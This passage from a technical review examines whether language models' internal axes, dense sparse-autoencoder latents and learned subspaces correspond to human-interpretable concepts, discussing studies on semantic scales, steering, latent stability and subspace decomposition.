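They tested the idea on a small artificial dataset of sentences about organisms. The first pattern separated animals from plants. Among the words, the second pattern separated mammals such as "dog" from other animals such as "trout". Among the contexts, however, the second pattern contrasted staying warm-blooded with living in water for animals, and growing roots with reproducing by pollen for plants. A person who read only the plant contexts would therefore name this pattern differently from a person who read only the animal contexts.

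Zhao and Thrampoulidis accept that some patterns have no meaning a person would recognise, and look for concepts in combinations of signs instead. In their example, the sign of one pattern identifies animals, a second sign narrows the group to mammals, and a third narrows it to felines, so only the broadest concept corresponds to a single axis. A researcher with ten patterns can choose three and fix their signs in 960 ways, so a few of these combinations will probably match a familiar category by luck.

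This mathematics describes an idealised model. It assumes that the vector for each context can be adjusted freely, unconstrained by the layers that compute it, and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. The vectors in real language models have far fewer dimensions. The matrix also records only whether a word can follow a context, not how often it does.

Yao and Xu (2025), in *Probability Signature*, showed in a more controlled setting that such statistics shape word vectors. They trained small networks to add two amounts, each between 11 and 20, to a starting number. In the ordinary task, different amounts lead to different ranges of answers, and the vectors for the amounts quickly fell into numerical order. When Yao and Xu changed the starting numbers so that every amount led to the same range of answers, the order still appeared, but more slowly,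 because the networks had to rely on which numbers occurred together in the input.

A third version used arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and neither statistic distinguished the amounts. A linear network failed at the task, and its vectors for the amounts all pointed in nearly the same direction. A network with a nonlinear function learned the task, and its vectors eventually became ordered. Linear theories like Saxe and colleagues' may therefore miss some of the structure that language models learn. When Yao and Xu trained a model with the Qwen2.5 architecture on ordinary text, their statistics matched the arrangement of its word vectors best for pairs of words that were strongly similar.

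Studies of training offer some support for the predicted order. *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) found that recurrent language models, an older type, learned parts of speech before topics. Topic is a broad property too, so breadth alone can't explain the order. Models may learn parts of speech first because these limit which word can come next almost everywhere in a text.

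*Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks the matrix of output vectors, one for each token, that models use to make predictions. In Pythia, the space spanned by the matrix's ten leading components moved most between steps 128 and 512, very early in training. In OLMo-2-7B, another open model, 512 components explained nearly all the variance at steps 150 and 1,000. By the end of training, 512 components explained only 26% to 41% of it in the models studied. This resembles the fall from 86% to 46% in the four-item example, where finer contrasts gradually take up a larger share. But these percentages describe only how the variance is distributed, so the early components could represent something as simple as how common each token is.

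### Semantic scales and human ratings

In the 1950s, psychologists began asking people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and fast–slow. Ratings on dozens of scales largely reduced to three components: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later researchers found similar components in many countries. Emotion researchers arrived at a comparable set, called valence, arousal and dominance. These are essentially the pleasantness, arousal and control ratings that de Varda and colleagues used to test units.

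Two studies looked for the same structure inside language models. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) examined the starting vector that a model assigns to each token. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) examined the residual stream, 30% of the way through a small model and halfway through a large one. Both studies compared the models with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words. Each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale.

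To build an axis for a scale such as good–bad, the researchers chose ten pairs of antonyms, including "good" and "bad" and "great" and "terrible". In the later study, the axis is the average difference between the vectors in each pair:

$$a = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(p_j - n_j\right),$$

where $p_j$ and $n_j$ are the vectors of the positive and negative words. The earlier study scaled each difference to the same length before averaging. Each survey word then receives a score according to its position along the axis. For the residual stream, Kozlowski and Boutyline obtained a word's vector by putting the word into four short prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaging the activation vectors.

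| | Starting vectors (2025) | Residual stream (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B | Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Words and scales | 301 words, 28 scales | 360 words, 32 scales |
| Correlation of word scores with human ratings | 0.3 to 0.7 | From above 0.3 to above 0.8 |
| Variance of word scores on first three components | 40% to 55% | Over 70% |
| Share per component if scales were unrelated | 3.6% | 3.1% |

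In the 2026 study, the correlations were slightly higher in the small Llama model than in the large one, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results. In the 2025 study, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 showed the same patterns as Gemma, though somewhat more weakly.

These correlations don't show that the model has a separate direction for each scale, because many of the scales overlap. If people's ratings of how beautiful something is have a correlation of 0.7 with their ratings of how good it is, a direction that perfectly tracked only goodness would also have a correlation of 0.7 with the beauty ratings. A model could therefore score high on every scale with mostly one good–bad direction and a few weaker ones.

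### Naming the three components

The first component is the easiest to name. In all three Gemma models, the good–bad scale contributed most to it, as it did in the survey. Kozlowski and Boutyline also found that, in the residual stream, the model's first component closely matched evaluation.

The second component was less clear. In Gemma, it depended most on whether things were colourful or blank, and savoury or bland, with "plain", "slow" and "base" at one end and "spicy", "fiery" and "charming" at the other. Kozlowski and colleagues describe this component as vibrancy rather than potency. The third component came closer to its human counterpart, with "rapid" and "danger" at one end and "calm" and "slow" at the other.

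Even the human components are open to interpretation. The scales that contributed most to the survey's second component were passive–active and slow–fast, which suggests activity. But its most extreme words were "lazy" and "soft" at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other, which suggests potency. Kozlowski and colleagues relied on the words and labeled the component potency. Someone who relied on the scales would have labeled it activity, and might have found the models' second component harder or easier to match.

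In the residual stream, the second and third components also matched the survey's poorly when Kozlowski and Boutyline compared them one at a time. The match was much better with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two spaces that correlate most strongly. The models' three components and the survey's three evidently span similar spaces, even though the individual axes differ.

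This is stronger evidence about a three-dimensional subspace than about its individual axes. Canonical correlation analysis uses the human ratings to choose the rotation, so the axes it returns are no longer the models' own. The mismatch may arise because the second and third components have similar variances, which would make the individual axes unstable. It may also arise because the models organise these meanings differently from people.

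### Steering and spillover

If the antonym axes overlap, steering a model along one should affect its judgements on another. Both studies tested this. In the 2026 version, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked a model whether it associated a word more with one antonym or the other, as in "soft" or "hard". While it processed the question, they changed the vector $w$ at the positions where the word appeared:

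$$w' = w + \alpha\,\|w\|\,\hat f,$$

where $\hat f$ is a different axis, such as ugly–beautiful, scaled to length 1. They set $\alpha$ to 0.33 and also repeated the test in the opposite direction. Changing only the word's own vector avoids simply forcing the model to output a particular answer.

Steering affected the second scale more when the cosine between the two axes was larger. For instance, pushing "piano" towards beautiful tends to make the model call it soft. In the 2025 study, which changed the starting vectors, steering shifted the smallest Gemma model's answers by about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely aligned pairs of scales. In Llama 3.1 70B, steering was roughly ten times weaker than in the 3B model, even on the target scale.

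Some of this follows from geometry. If the cosine between two axes is 0.3, moving a word one unit along the first also moves it 0.3 units along the second. The experiments also show that the models' answers follow these movements, which is evidence that later layers use the directions. However, both experiments moved words along antonym axes, so neither tests the effect of moving a word along a principal component.

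### Did the choice of scales create the components?

A more basic problem is that the researchers chose the axes before they ran PCA. They ran it on the antonym axes or on the words' scores along them, rather than on the activation vectors that a model produces on ordinary text. If most of the chosen axes measure whether things are good or bad, the first component will also separate good from bad.

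The size of this effect is easy to calculate. If $k$ scales all have a correlation of $r$ with one another, they produce a component with variance

$$\lambda = 1 + (k-1)\,r,$$

where each single scale has a variance of 1. Suppose there are 32 scales, 20 of which concern evaluation and have a correlation of 0.4 with one another, while the other 12 are unrelated. The evaluation component then has a variance of 8.6 and accounts for 27% of the total. With only eight evaluative scales, its share falls to 12%, although nothing about the model has changed. The percentages in the table therefore describe the list of scales as well as the model.

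The same objection has less force against the agreement between models and people. Twenty of the scales come from a 1958 study designed to cover the range of meanings thoroughly, long before language models existed. Adding similar scales can raise the share of one component, but it won't make a model agree with people about which scales go together. Kozlowski and colleagues measured this agreement in Gemma 3 12B. Pairs of scales that correlated highly in the survey also tended to correlate highly in the model, and the correlation between the two sets of values was 0.82. It was 0.73 when they used the model's whole vocabulary instead of the survey words, and 0.76 when they used the cosines between the axes.

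Even if a model's good–bad direction resembles the human one, it may not be among the model's directions of greatest variance. A researcher could test this by running PCA on the model's representations of ordinary text and fixing the components before measuring how well each one tracks the human ratings.

Whitening rescales a set of vectors until they vary equally in every direction, as ICA does before finding a rotation. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the starting vectors in their 2025 study, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They argue that people's judgements draw on the shared variance that whitening removes. The drop could also occur because whitening magnifies weak directions that may be largely noise. Since about 80% of the correlation remained, most of the agreement with people doesn't depend on which directions vary most.

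### Topics in raw hidden states

Saglam and colleagues studied the activation vectors of whole abstracts and did not use antonym axes. They found that a flat boundary can separate most pairs of scientific fields and that the vectors occupy a small part of the available space. Often, fewer than 10% of the principal components accounted for nearly all the variance. They conclude that broad semantic information lies in low-dimensional subspaces.

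Chance doesn't explain the separation in the larger models. Points with random labels usually stop being separable once there are more than about twice as many points as dimensions, and even the smallest pair of fields had about 31,000 abstracts, roughly six times the 5,120 dimensions of the widest model. More pairs were perfectly separable in larger models: all 15 in the best layers of Mistral-24B and Llama 3.1-8B, eight in GPT-2 XL, and none in the smallest GPT-2, although a boundary in that model still classified 96.7% of abstracts correctly. Larger models also have more dimensions, which makes separation easier, so the trend may not mean that they represent the fields better.

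Saglam and colleagues also masked the rarer words, which are often technical terms. Computer science and electrical engineering became inseparable at the 10% threshold, but most other pairs remained highly separable at thresholds of 50% to 60%. The vectors must therefore record more than a few subject-specific terms.

But the separation and the small number of components are two different findings, because the researchers looked for boundaries in the full space, not in the space of the leading components. Ten per cent of 4,096 is still about 400 components, which is too many to read one by one, and the difference between two topics could lie along any of them.

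A direction can separate two topics clearly while accounting for little of the total variance. Suppose two topics are equally common, the vectors within each topic have a variance of 1 in each of 400 directions, and the topics' centres are 6 apart. A boundary halfway between the centres would misplace only about one abstract in 740. Yet the difference between the topics would contribute just 9 to a total variance of 409, or about 2%, and the topic direction would have a variance of 10. If 15 other directions each had a variance of 20, because of differences in length or style for instance, PCA would rank the topic direction sixteenth.

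Saglam and colleagues report that the leading components capture that a passage is broadly about physics, while lower ones pick out subfields such as condensed matter and particle physics. They inspected the abstracts that stood out on the lower components and found vocabulary from particular subfields. The claim about the leading components is doubtful because they computed components separately for each field, so being about physics doesn't vary among the physics abstracts. Their formula decomposes the vectors without first subtracting the mean, so the leading direction probably reflects what the abstracts have in common. The claim about subfields is more promising, since subfields do vary within the sample, but reading the most extreme abstracts is only a first step towards identifying what an axis represents.

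### Variance and the next token

Activations might vary a lot along a direction that has little to do with what the model does. Guda tested this in 18 models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters by measuring the angle between the principal components of the activation vectors and the output vector of the predicted token, which Guda called the prediction direction.

Across ten models trained to follow instructions, the average angle was 83.8 degrees for questions with one-token answers, 86.7 for the openings of stories and 85.8 for a mixture that included code, mathematics and several languages. These angles are close to perpendicular, so Guda concludes that most of the models' variation lies away from the prediction. If Guda is right, a researcher who studies only the leading components will miss much of what determines the next token.

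The angles are less striking than they appear. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine of 0.016 between a random direction and a single axis corresponds to about 89 degrees, so an angle of 84 degrees to one axis would be closer than chance. If the angle is to a whole set of components, the comparison changes. The squared cosine between a random direction and the space spanned by $k$ axes is on average

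$$\cos^2\theta = \frac{k}{4096}.$$

Chance alone would produce angles of 83.8 to 86.7 degrees if $k$ were between about 48 and 14, so these angles give little reason to think that models actively turn the prediction away from the directions of greatest variance. At the last layer, the angle for one-token answers fell to about 73 degrees, which chance would produce only with roughly 350 components. The prediction is therefore probably closer to those directions at this layer, just before the output, than a random direction would be.

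A component could also matter without pointing towards the next token, since later layers may use it or it may affect later tokens. Guda's interventions are more informative about this than the angles. At about 70% of each model's depth, Guda removed the prediction direction from the vectors and found the 12 components along which what remained varied most across story openings. Guda then applied a random rotation within those 12 directions, repeating it for every new token. This scrambled whatever the directions held without changing its overall size.

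Scrambling the leading components changed the text almost immediately, and in 64% of cases the first token was different. Scrambling the next 16 components changed the first token in only 28% of cases, and on average the text stayed the same for between five and six tokens. Scrambling a random set of 12 directions had less effect than either. The leading components clearly affect the text, even though they are perpendicular to the prediction direction by construction.

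Part of this difference may reflect how far each rotation moved the vectors. A rotation moves a vector further if more of its length lies in the rotated directions, and the leading components have the most variance by definition. The random set had the same number of directions but less variance, so rotating it moved the vectors less. A fairer control would move the vectors the same distance in random directions.

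Low-variance directions also matter, at least collectively. In another experiment, Guda disturbed the vectors once, at an early layer. Scrambling the thousands of low-variance directions changed the next-token probabilities 50 to 1,000 times as much as disturbing the leading ones. Individually, though, the leading directions had far more influence. Randomly rotating about four of them had roughly the same effect as halving the values along thousands of the others. Later layers also largely repaired the damage to the leading directions, turning them back to within about two degrees of their original orientation in models without specialised expert subnetworks, so a single small disturbance can make a component look less important than it is.

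The leading components may represent the type of response. When Guda scrambled the first 12, the models switched to a different type of response in 42% of outputs, such as offering writing advice or analysing the grammar of a story opening instead of continuing the story. Scrambling the next 16 caused such switches in only 9% of outputs. More often, the models still wrote a story but changed its events. The type of response is a broad property that a person can name, but Guda scrambled the 12 directions together, so it could belong to one of them or be spread across them all.

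## What sparse autoencoders reveal about dense directions

SAEs offer another way to find a model's broad directions, because some of their latents fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Researchers call these latents dense. They are puzzling because training pushes an SAE to use only a few latents at a time. In an SAE that keeps 64 of 16,384 latents active, the average latent fires on about 0.4% of tokens.

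The training objective allows dense latents because it limits how many latents are active on each token, not how often any one of them is active. If a direction helps to reconstruct almost every token, an SAE can reduce its error by keeping a latent for that direction active most of the time. But people find dense latents hard to describe from the passages that activate them, and some researchers have suspected that they are a by-product of training and added penalties to get rid of them.

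Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that dense latents reflect directions the model itself uses. If they are right, dense latents point to the broad directions that researchers hope to find by searching through units or principal components, although the latents are not intrinsic axes themselves.

### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are only a by-product of training, in which case their number should barely depend on which directions the activations contain. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, and removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation vector. An SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equally large set of non-dense latents had no such effect. The result held for dictionaries of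 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents, which levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

This is good evidence that the density comes from the model's activations. It doesn't show what the removed directions contain, because removing a direction that held only extreme values could have the same effect.

### Two latents for one axis

A latent's activity cannot be negative, so one latent can represent only one side of an axis. Suppose the vectors' positions $t$ along a direction $d$ are positive for some tokens and negative for others. An SAE then needs two latents pointing in opposite directions:

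$$t\,d = \max(t,0)\,d + \max(-t,0)\,(-d).$$

Only one of the latents is active at a time. If $t$ is positive as often as it is negative, each latent fires on about half of all tokens, the top of the range for dense latents.

Sun and colleagues found many such pairs. For each latent $i$, they calculated an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\Big[\cos\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot\cos\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}, W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)\Big],$$

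where $W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ are the latent's encoder and decoder directions. If both cosines are −0.95, for example, the score is 0.90. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers did not observe any. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in JumpReLU SAEs, a design in which each latent has its own learned threshold.

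Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, treat the splitting as a flaw and remove its cause. Their SAE keeps the $k$ values farthest from zero, along with their signs:

$$\mathrm{AbsTopK}_k(u)_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } |u_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Given the values (2, −3, 0.5, 1) and $k=2$, an ordinary TopK SAE keeps 2 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 2 and −3. One AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in sentences that differed only in that word. On four models with up to 4 billion parameters, AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at the same sparsity, and did better on most of the benchmarks Zhu and colleagues used. Part of the gain in accuracy probably comes from extra capacity, since one signed latent can replace a pair of opposed latents, so a dictionary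 of the same size can cover more directions.

The two ends of a signed latent may not form a meaningful contrast. When Elhage and colleagues' toy network stored four unrelated features in two dimensions, it placed them in two opposite pairs. A signed latent could exactly recover the line through one of these pairs, with an unrelated feature at each end. Researchers therefore have to interpret both ends, as they do with a principal component.

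### Six classes of dense latent

To find out what dense latents track, Sun and colleagues examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. They used automated tests to sort the latents into six classes.

| Class | What the latents seem to track | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
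| Context-binding | Whichever idea is active in the current text | Over 75% of changes under steering go the intended way |
| Nullspace | Signals with little direct effect on which token comes next | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most boosted or most suppressed tokens share it |
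| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Predictive score (AUC) above 0.75 |
| PCA | The first principal component | Cosine above 0.75 |

The position latents are the easiest to name. Sun and colleagues took 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and measured where each token fell along a latent's decoder direction, so the results include tokens on which the latent doesn't fire. Directions that tracked sentences and paragraphs were common before layer 10, while those that tracked distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model. Inserting extra line breaks did not disturb a paragraph-tracking direction, which suggests that it follows real paragraph breaks. It makes sense for this information to be dense, since a model always needs a rough estimate of how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop.

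In early layers, some latents fire mainly on content words rather than on words such as "the" and "in". Whether a token was a content word predicted the activity of many of these latents with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers adopted this broad grouping after finer parts of speech predicted activity less well, so it needs to be confirmed on latents that were not used to choose it.

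Alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer, where they raise or lower the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Of 114 such latents, 21 were dense, a fifth of the layer's dense latents. The latent for "R" fired on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with that letter. A narrower latent for "br" fired on 0.6%, an example of feature splitting.

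Nullspace latents account for about 40% of the dense latents in the last layer. They lie largely along directions that the model's output matrix maps to nearly zero, so their effect on the next token has to be indirect. Just before the output, the model rescales each activation vector to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a vector that affects the output has length 3 and the part that doesn't has length 4. The whole vector then has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the first part to 0.6. Without the second part, the first would have length 1, so the differences between the tokens' scores would be two-thirds larger and the top-scoring token would get a higher probability.

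The experiments fit this account. Removing one pair of nullspace latents lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling factor fixed. Other nullspace latents had hardly any effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest some may track attention sinks.

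The last class is small. One opposed pair lies close to the first principal component, but the researchers could not readily interpret it. The other dense latents had little of their length in even the first five components. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, an earlier workshop paper, had reported more broadly that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. The model in the later study has broad directions that people can name, such as position in a sentence, but someone who examined only its top five components would probably miss them.

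Together the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. None of the classes is a broad property of meaning such as sentiment or formality, though the tests were not designed to find one.

### Steering a latent whose meaning changes

Context-binding latents appear mostly in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text. In one passage, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. When a language model was asked to describe one of these latents using examples from a single text, it gave specific answers, such as a particular series of novels. Its descriptions became vague when the examples came from several texts, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

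Sun and colleagues used steering to test whether these directions affect what the model writes. They gave Gemma-2-2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active. The model then continued the text three times, once without steering and once steered towards each of the two latents. To steer, they removed the pair's contribution and added the chosen direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. A second language model judged which latent's phrases each continuation resembled more, or whether the answer was unclear.

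The researchers counted how often steering changed the judge's verdict and what share of those changes went in the intended direction. For one pair in layer 13, that share was 81.5%, compared with about half if the changes were random. They then compared two sources of example phrases for the 11 best pairs, from layers 12 to 17. The judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the phrases came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

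The first comparison is easier than the second for a reason unrelated to the latents: a continuation shares names and vocabulary with the text it continues, so almost any phrase from that text is easier to compare with it than a phrase from elsewhere. The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence than the clarity of the verdicts. Sun and colleagues also accept that the latents might represent some general property too abstract for the judge to recognise. Even so, steering often brought back the specific idea that the latent had accompanied earlier in the same text, as their explanation predicts. They compare such a direction to a register, a small storage slot in a computer whose contents change as a program runs.

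### A function without a fixed concept

A direction can therefore do something consistent in a model without matching a concept that a person could label across texts. If the casino latent marks healthcare in a second passage and a band in a third, its correlation with any fixed topic will be close to zero over a large sample. A test based on labels would reject it, even though steering along it changes the output predictably.

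Nullspace latents also differ from concepts in that nobody could label them by reading the text alone. They relate to the model's uncertainty, which is easy to describe but is a property of the model's prediction. A reader can, however, label position, content words and the first letter of the next word in any text.

These cases show that a direction that fails a label-based test may not be arbitrary, and that one that has an effect under steering may not carry a concept. Only the position, content-word and alphabet directions support the claim that a model's own axes carry human concepts, and people found them by training SAEs rather than by reading intrinsic axes.

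### Do dense latents only absorb extreme activations?

Some dense latents may exist simply because massive activations produce a huge first component that an SAE has to reconstruct. Delisle and Tan showed that in a TopK SAE, a single latent can point along this component, or several latents, which they call tiles, can each point partly along it while their other parts cancel.

Suppose two latents each have a cosine of 0.5 with the first component and their remaining parts are opposite. If both are active at strength 1, they add up to a vector of length 1 along the component. One aligned latent would produce the same vector with half the total activity. Training does not favor either solution in a TopK SAE with active latents to spare, because TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly.

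Across ten models, each dictionary contained 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the latents in use. At most 2.6% of the tiles had a counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random seed. Yet tiles often looked important, apparently because switching one off disrupts the cancellation between the others. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match in another training run. Adding a penalty on total activity, which favours aligned latents, raised the share with a match from 6% to 95%. A large effect on the model is therefore poor evidence that a latent represents a distinct feature.

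Gemma-2-2B, the main model Sun and colleagues studied, was among the least affected. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs for that model, 87% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run. Two latents lay close to the first component and recurred every time. These may be the two ends of the axis that Sun and colleagues found.

Extreme values also do not easily explain density by themselves. They often occur on only about 1% of tokens, so a latent that fires only on those tokens is sparse. In Llama-3.1-8B, 62 of the latents that rebuilt the first component fired almost exclusively on the marker at the start of the text. Extreme values could still cause density indirectly. A few extreme tokens shift the average of all the vectors, which leaves the ordinary tokens slightly on the opposite side of that average, and a latent pointing toward that side could be active on almost every token. *High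 Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, another workshop paper, reported that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's constant offset, which would fit this explanation.

The explanation fits some of the six classes better than others. It is plausible for the pair along the first component and for the nullspace latents that don't affect entropy. It works badly for the position latents, because a rank correlation gives little weight to one extreme token among 1,024. There is also no obvious reason why extreme values would produce a latent for words beginning with "R". It is not known whether the explanation applies to the unexplained majority of dense latents. An informative experiment would be to remove only the first component, retrain the SAE and count the dense latents. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs this way, adding the component back afterwards, but they studied the importance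 of latents and the accuracy of reconstruction, not density.

### Different latents, similar subspaces

Massive activations explain why the most important latents vary between runs, but not why so many ordinary ones do. Even after removing the first component, Delisle and Tan found matches for only 44% to 68% of all latents. To study this wider problem, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, June 2026). They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a latent whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7.

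About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Switching off unstable latents did less damage to the model than switching off stable ones, even when four times as many were switched off. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents but only 11% of those of stable ones.

As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied fewer directions than the stable ones, and their main directions in one run accounted for the unstable latents in another run almost as well as that run's own main directions did. Suppose one SAE places latents along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another uses a rotated set that includes the direction $(1,1,1)/\sqrt{3}$. This direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each axis, so it counts as unmatched, although both sets span the same space.

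To check whether this could produce the observed pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that real models may have other sources of instability. The shared subspaces in GPT-2 are also large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the model's 768, or roughly 450 to 500 directions.

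In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that SAE latents in Pythia-70M with many close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones. Crowding alone therefore doesn't make latents unstable, although the researchers had expected features crowded into a small space to give an SAE the most freedom to choose different axes. A crowded latent could find a match by luck because so many directions lie nearby. But the matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best matches.

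The unstable latents in the GPT-2 study fire on only 0.18% of tokens on average, so they are not the dense ones. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reported that the subspace spanned by dense latents is robust to the seed, while the individual latents are not. This is to be expected, because sparsity does not favour the true axes when features are always present. Two such features need two active latents on every token, however the latents are rotated. If the two features rarely occur together, latents aligned with them can represent most tokens with one active latent, whereas rotated latents would need two. Sun and colleagues therefore warn that their dense latents may be mixtures of the model's own dense features. For example, the latents that track sentences were hard to tell apart from those that track paragraphs.

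Latents can also be interpretable without being stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents recurred, yet their automated descriptions could still score well. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

### Finding subspaces without labels

If subspaces are more reproducible than single latents, it makes sense to look for them directly. Huang and Hahn (2025) propose a way to do this in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. Their approach lies between reading single axes and separating single features. It starts from the idea that many features exclude one another, as when the previous token can be "the" or "under" but not both. Features that never occur together can overlap in one subspace without interfering, while features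 that do occur together need perpendicular subspaces. Each subspace would then work like a variable whose possible values are the features inside it.

Their method, neighbor distance minimization, rotates the activation space and divides the new coordinates into blocks. If $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of vector $n$ in block $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour within that block, the method looks for the rotation $R$ that minimises

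$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\, \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big), \qquad R^\top R = I.$$

In a simple example, three mutually exclusive features lie in a horizontal plane and two more lie along the vertical axis, and each activation vector combines one feature from each group. Seen from above, all the vectors fall on three lines, so every point has a close neighbour. Seen from the side, the two groups mix and the points spread out over a plane. Keeping neighbours close therefore favours the division that separates the groups. The method starts with small blocks of equal size and merges two of them if the contents of one still reveal too much about the contents of the other. In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, it recovered a six-dimensional subspace for each group almost perfectly.

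Huang and Hahn ran a harder test on GPT-2, using tasks for which earlier research had identified what information the model uses and where. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a sentence that differed in a single fact, such as the previous token or the last two digits of a year. If that fact has its own subspace, only one replacement should change the output much. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect.

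Huang and Hahn's subspaces averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of SAE latents and 0.38 or 0.32 for blocks of principal components, depending on their order. Blocks of native coordinates scored 0.21, the same as randomly rotated ones. This doesn't contradict de Varda and colleagues' small advantage for native axes, because blocks test groups of units, not single ones. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Huang and Hahn reported its best settings on these same tests and used its block sizes for every alternative. Before they adjusted for the size and variance of the subspaces, the SAE clusters did better than the new method on two of the five tests.

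Many of the subspaces were also interpretable. For one occurrence of "a" in layer 4, Huang and Hahn searched each subspace for other tokens with similar contents. One subspace encoded the current token, another the previous token ("under"), a third the position in the text, and a fourth the topic, which concerned licences and permission. These four subspaces kept their roles across other inputs, although the meaning of some subspaces could vary with the pattern in the text. Topic, the kind of broad concept that people hope to find on an axis, occupied a subspace of many dimensions.

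The method also produced useful divisions in two larger models. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text stating falsely that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then had it complete the same statement. On questions of this kind, the model followed the text about 60% of the time and otherwise used what it had learned in training. They then replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a version about an invented person, about whom the model had learned nothing. After this change, the model followed the text every time. A different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the model's use of the text.

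Some of the smaller subspaces had no clear interpretation, and the assumption that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular may be wrong. The search also began with blocks of at least 32 dimensions. Huang and Hahn think variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, probably occupy much smaller subspaces, so their method would not isolate a single sentiment axis even if the model had one.

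## Comparing dense axes with sparse features on the same task

Researchers have compared principal components, units and SAE latents by how well they reconstruct activation vectors, how easy they are to describe, and how well they detect concepts, steer the model and locate the variables it uses. Some of the results are evidence about whether intrinsic axes carry concepts, while others only show which method does a particular job better.

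### Rebuilding activation vectors

Delisle and Tan gave each method 64 numbers per token and measured how much of the activations' variance it failed to reproduce. They left out the first principal component, which massive activations inflate, so the share of variance unexplained is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|Q(x - \hat x)\|^2}{\sum \|Q(x-\mu)\|^2}, \qquad Q = I - v_1 v_1^\top,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction, $\mu$ is the mean vector and $v_1$ is the first component's direction.

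Fixed PCA describes every token with the next 64 components. For each token, adaptive PCA keeps the 64 components with the largest absolute scores. The SAE keeps 64 active latents per token from a dictionary with four latents for every dimension. The last column shows results for SAEs trained after removing the first component.

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard SAE | SAE without first component |
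|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
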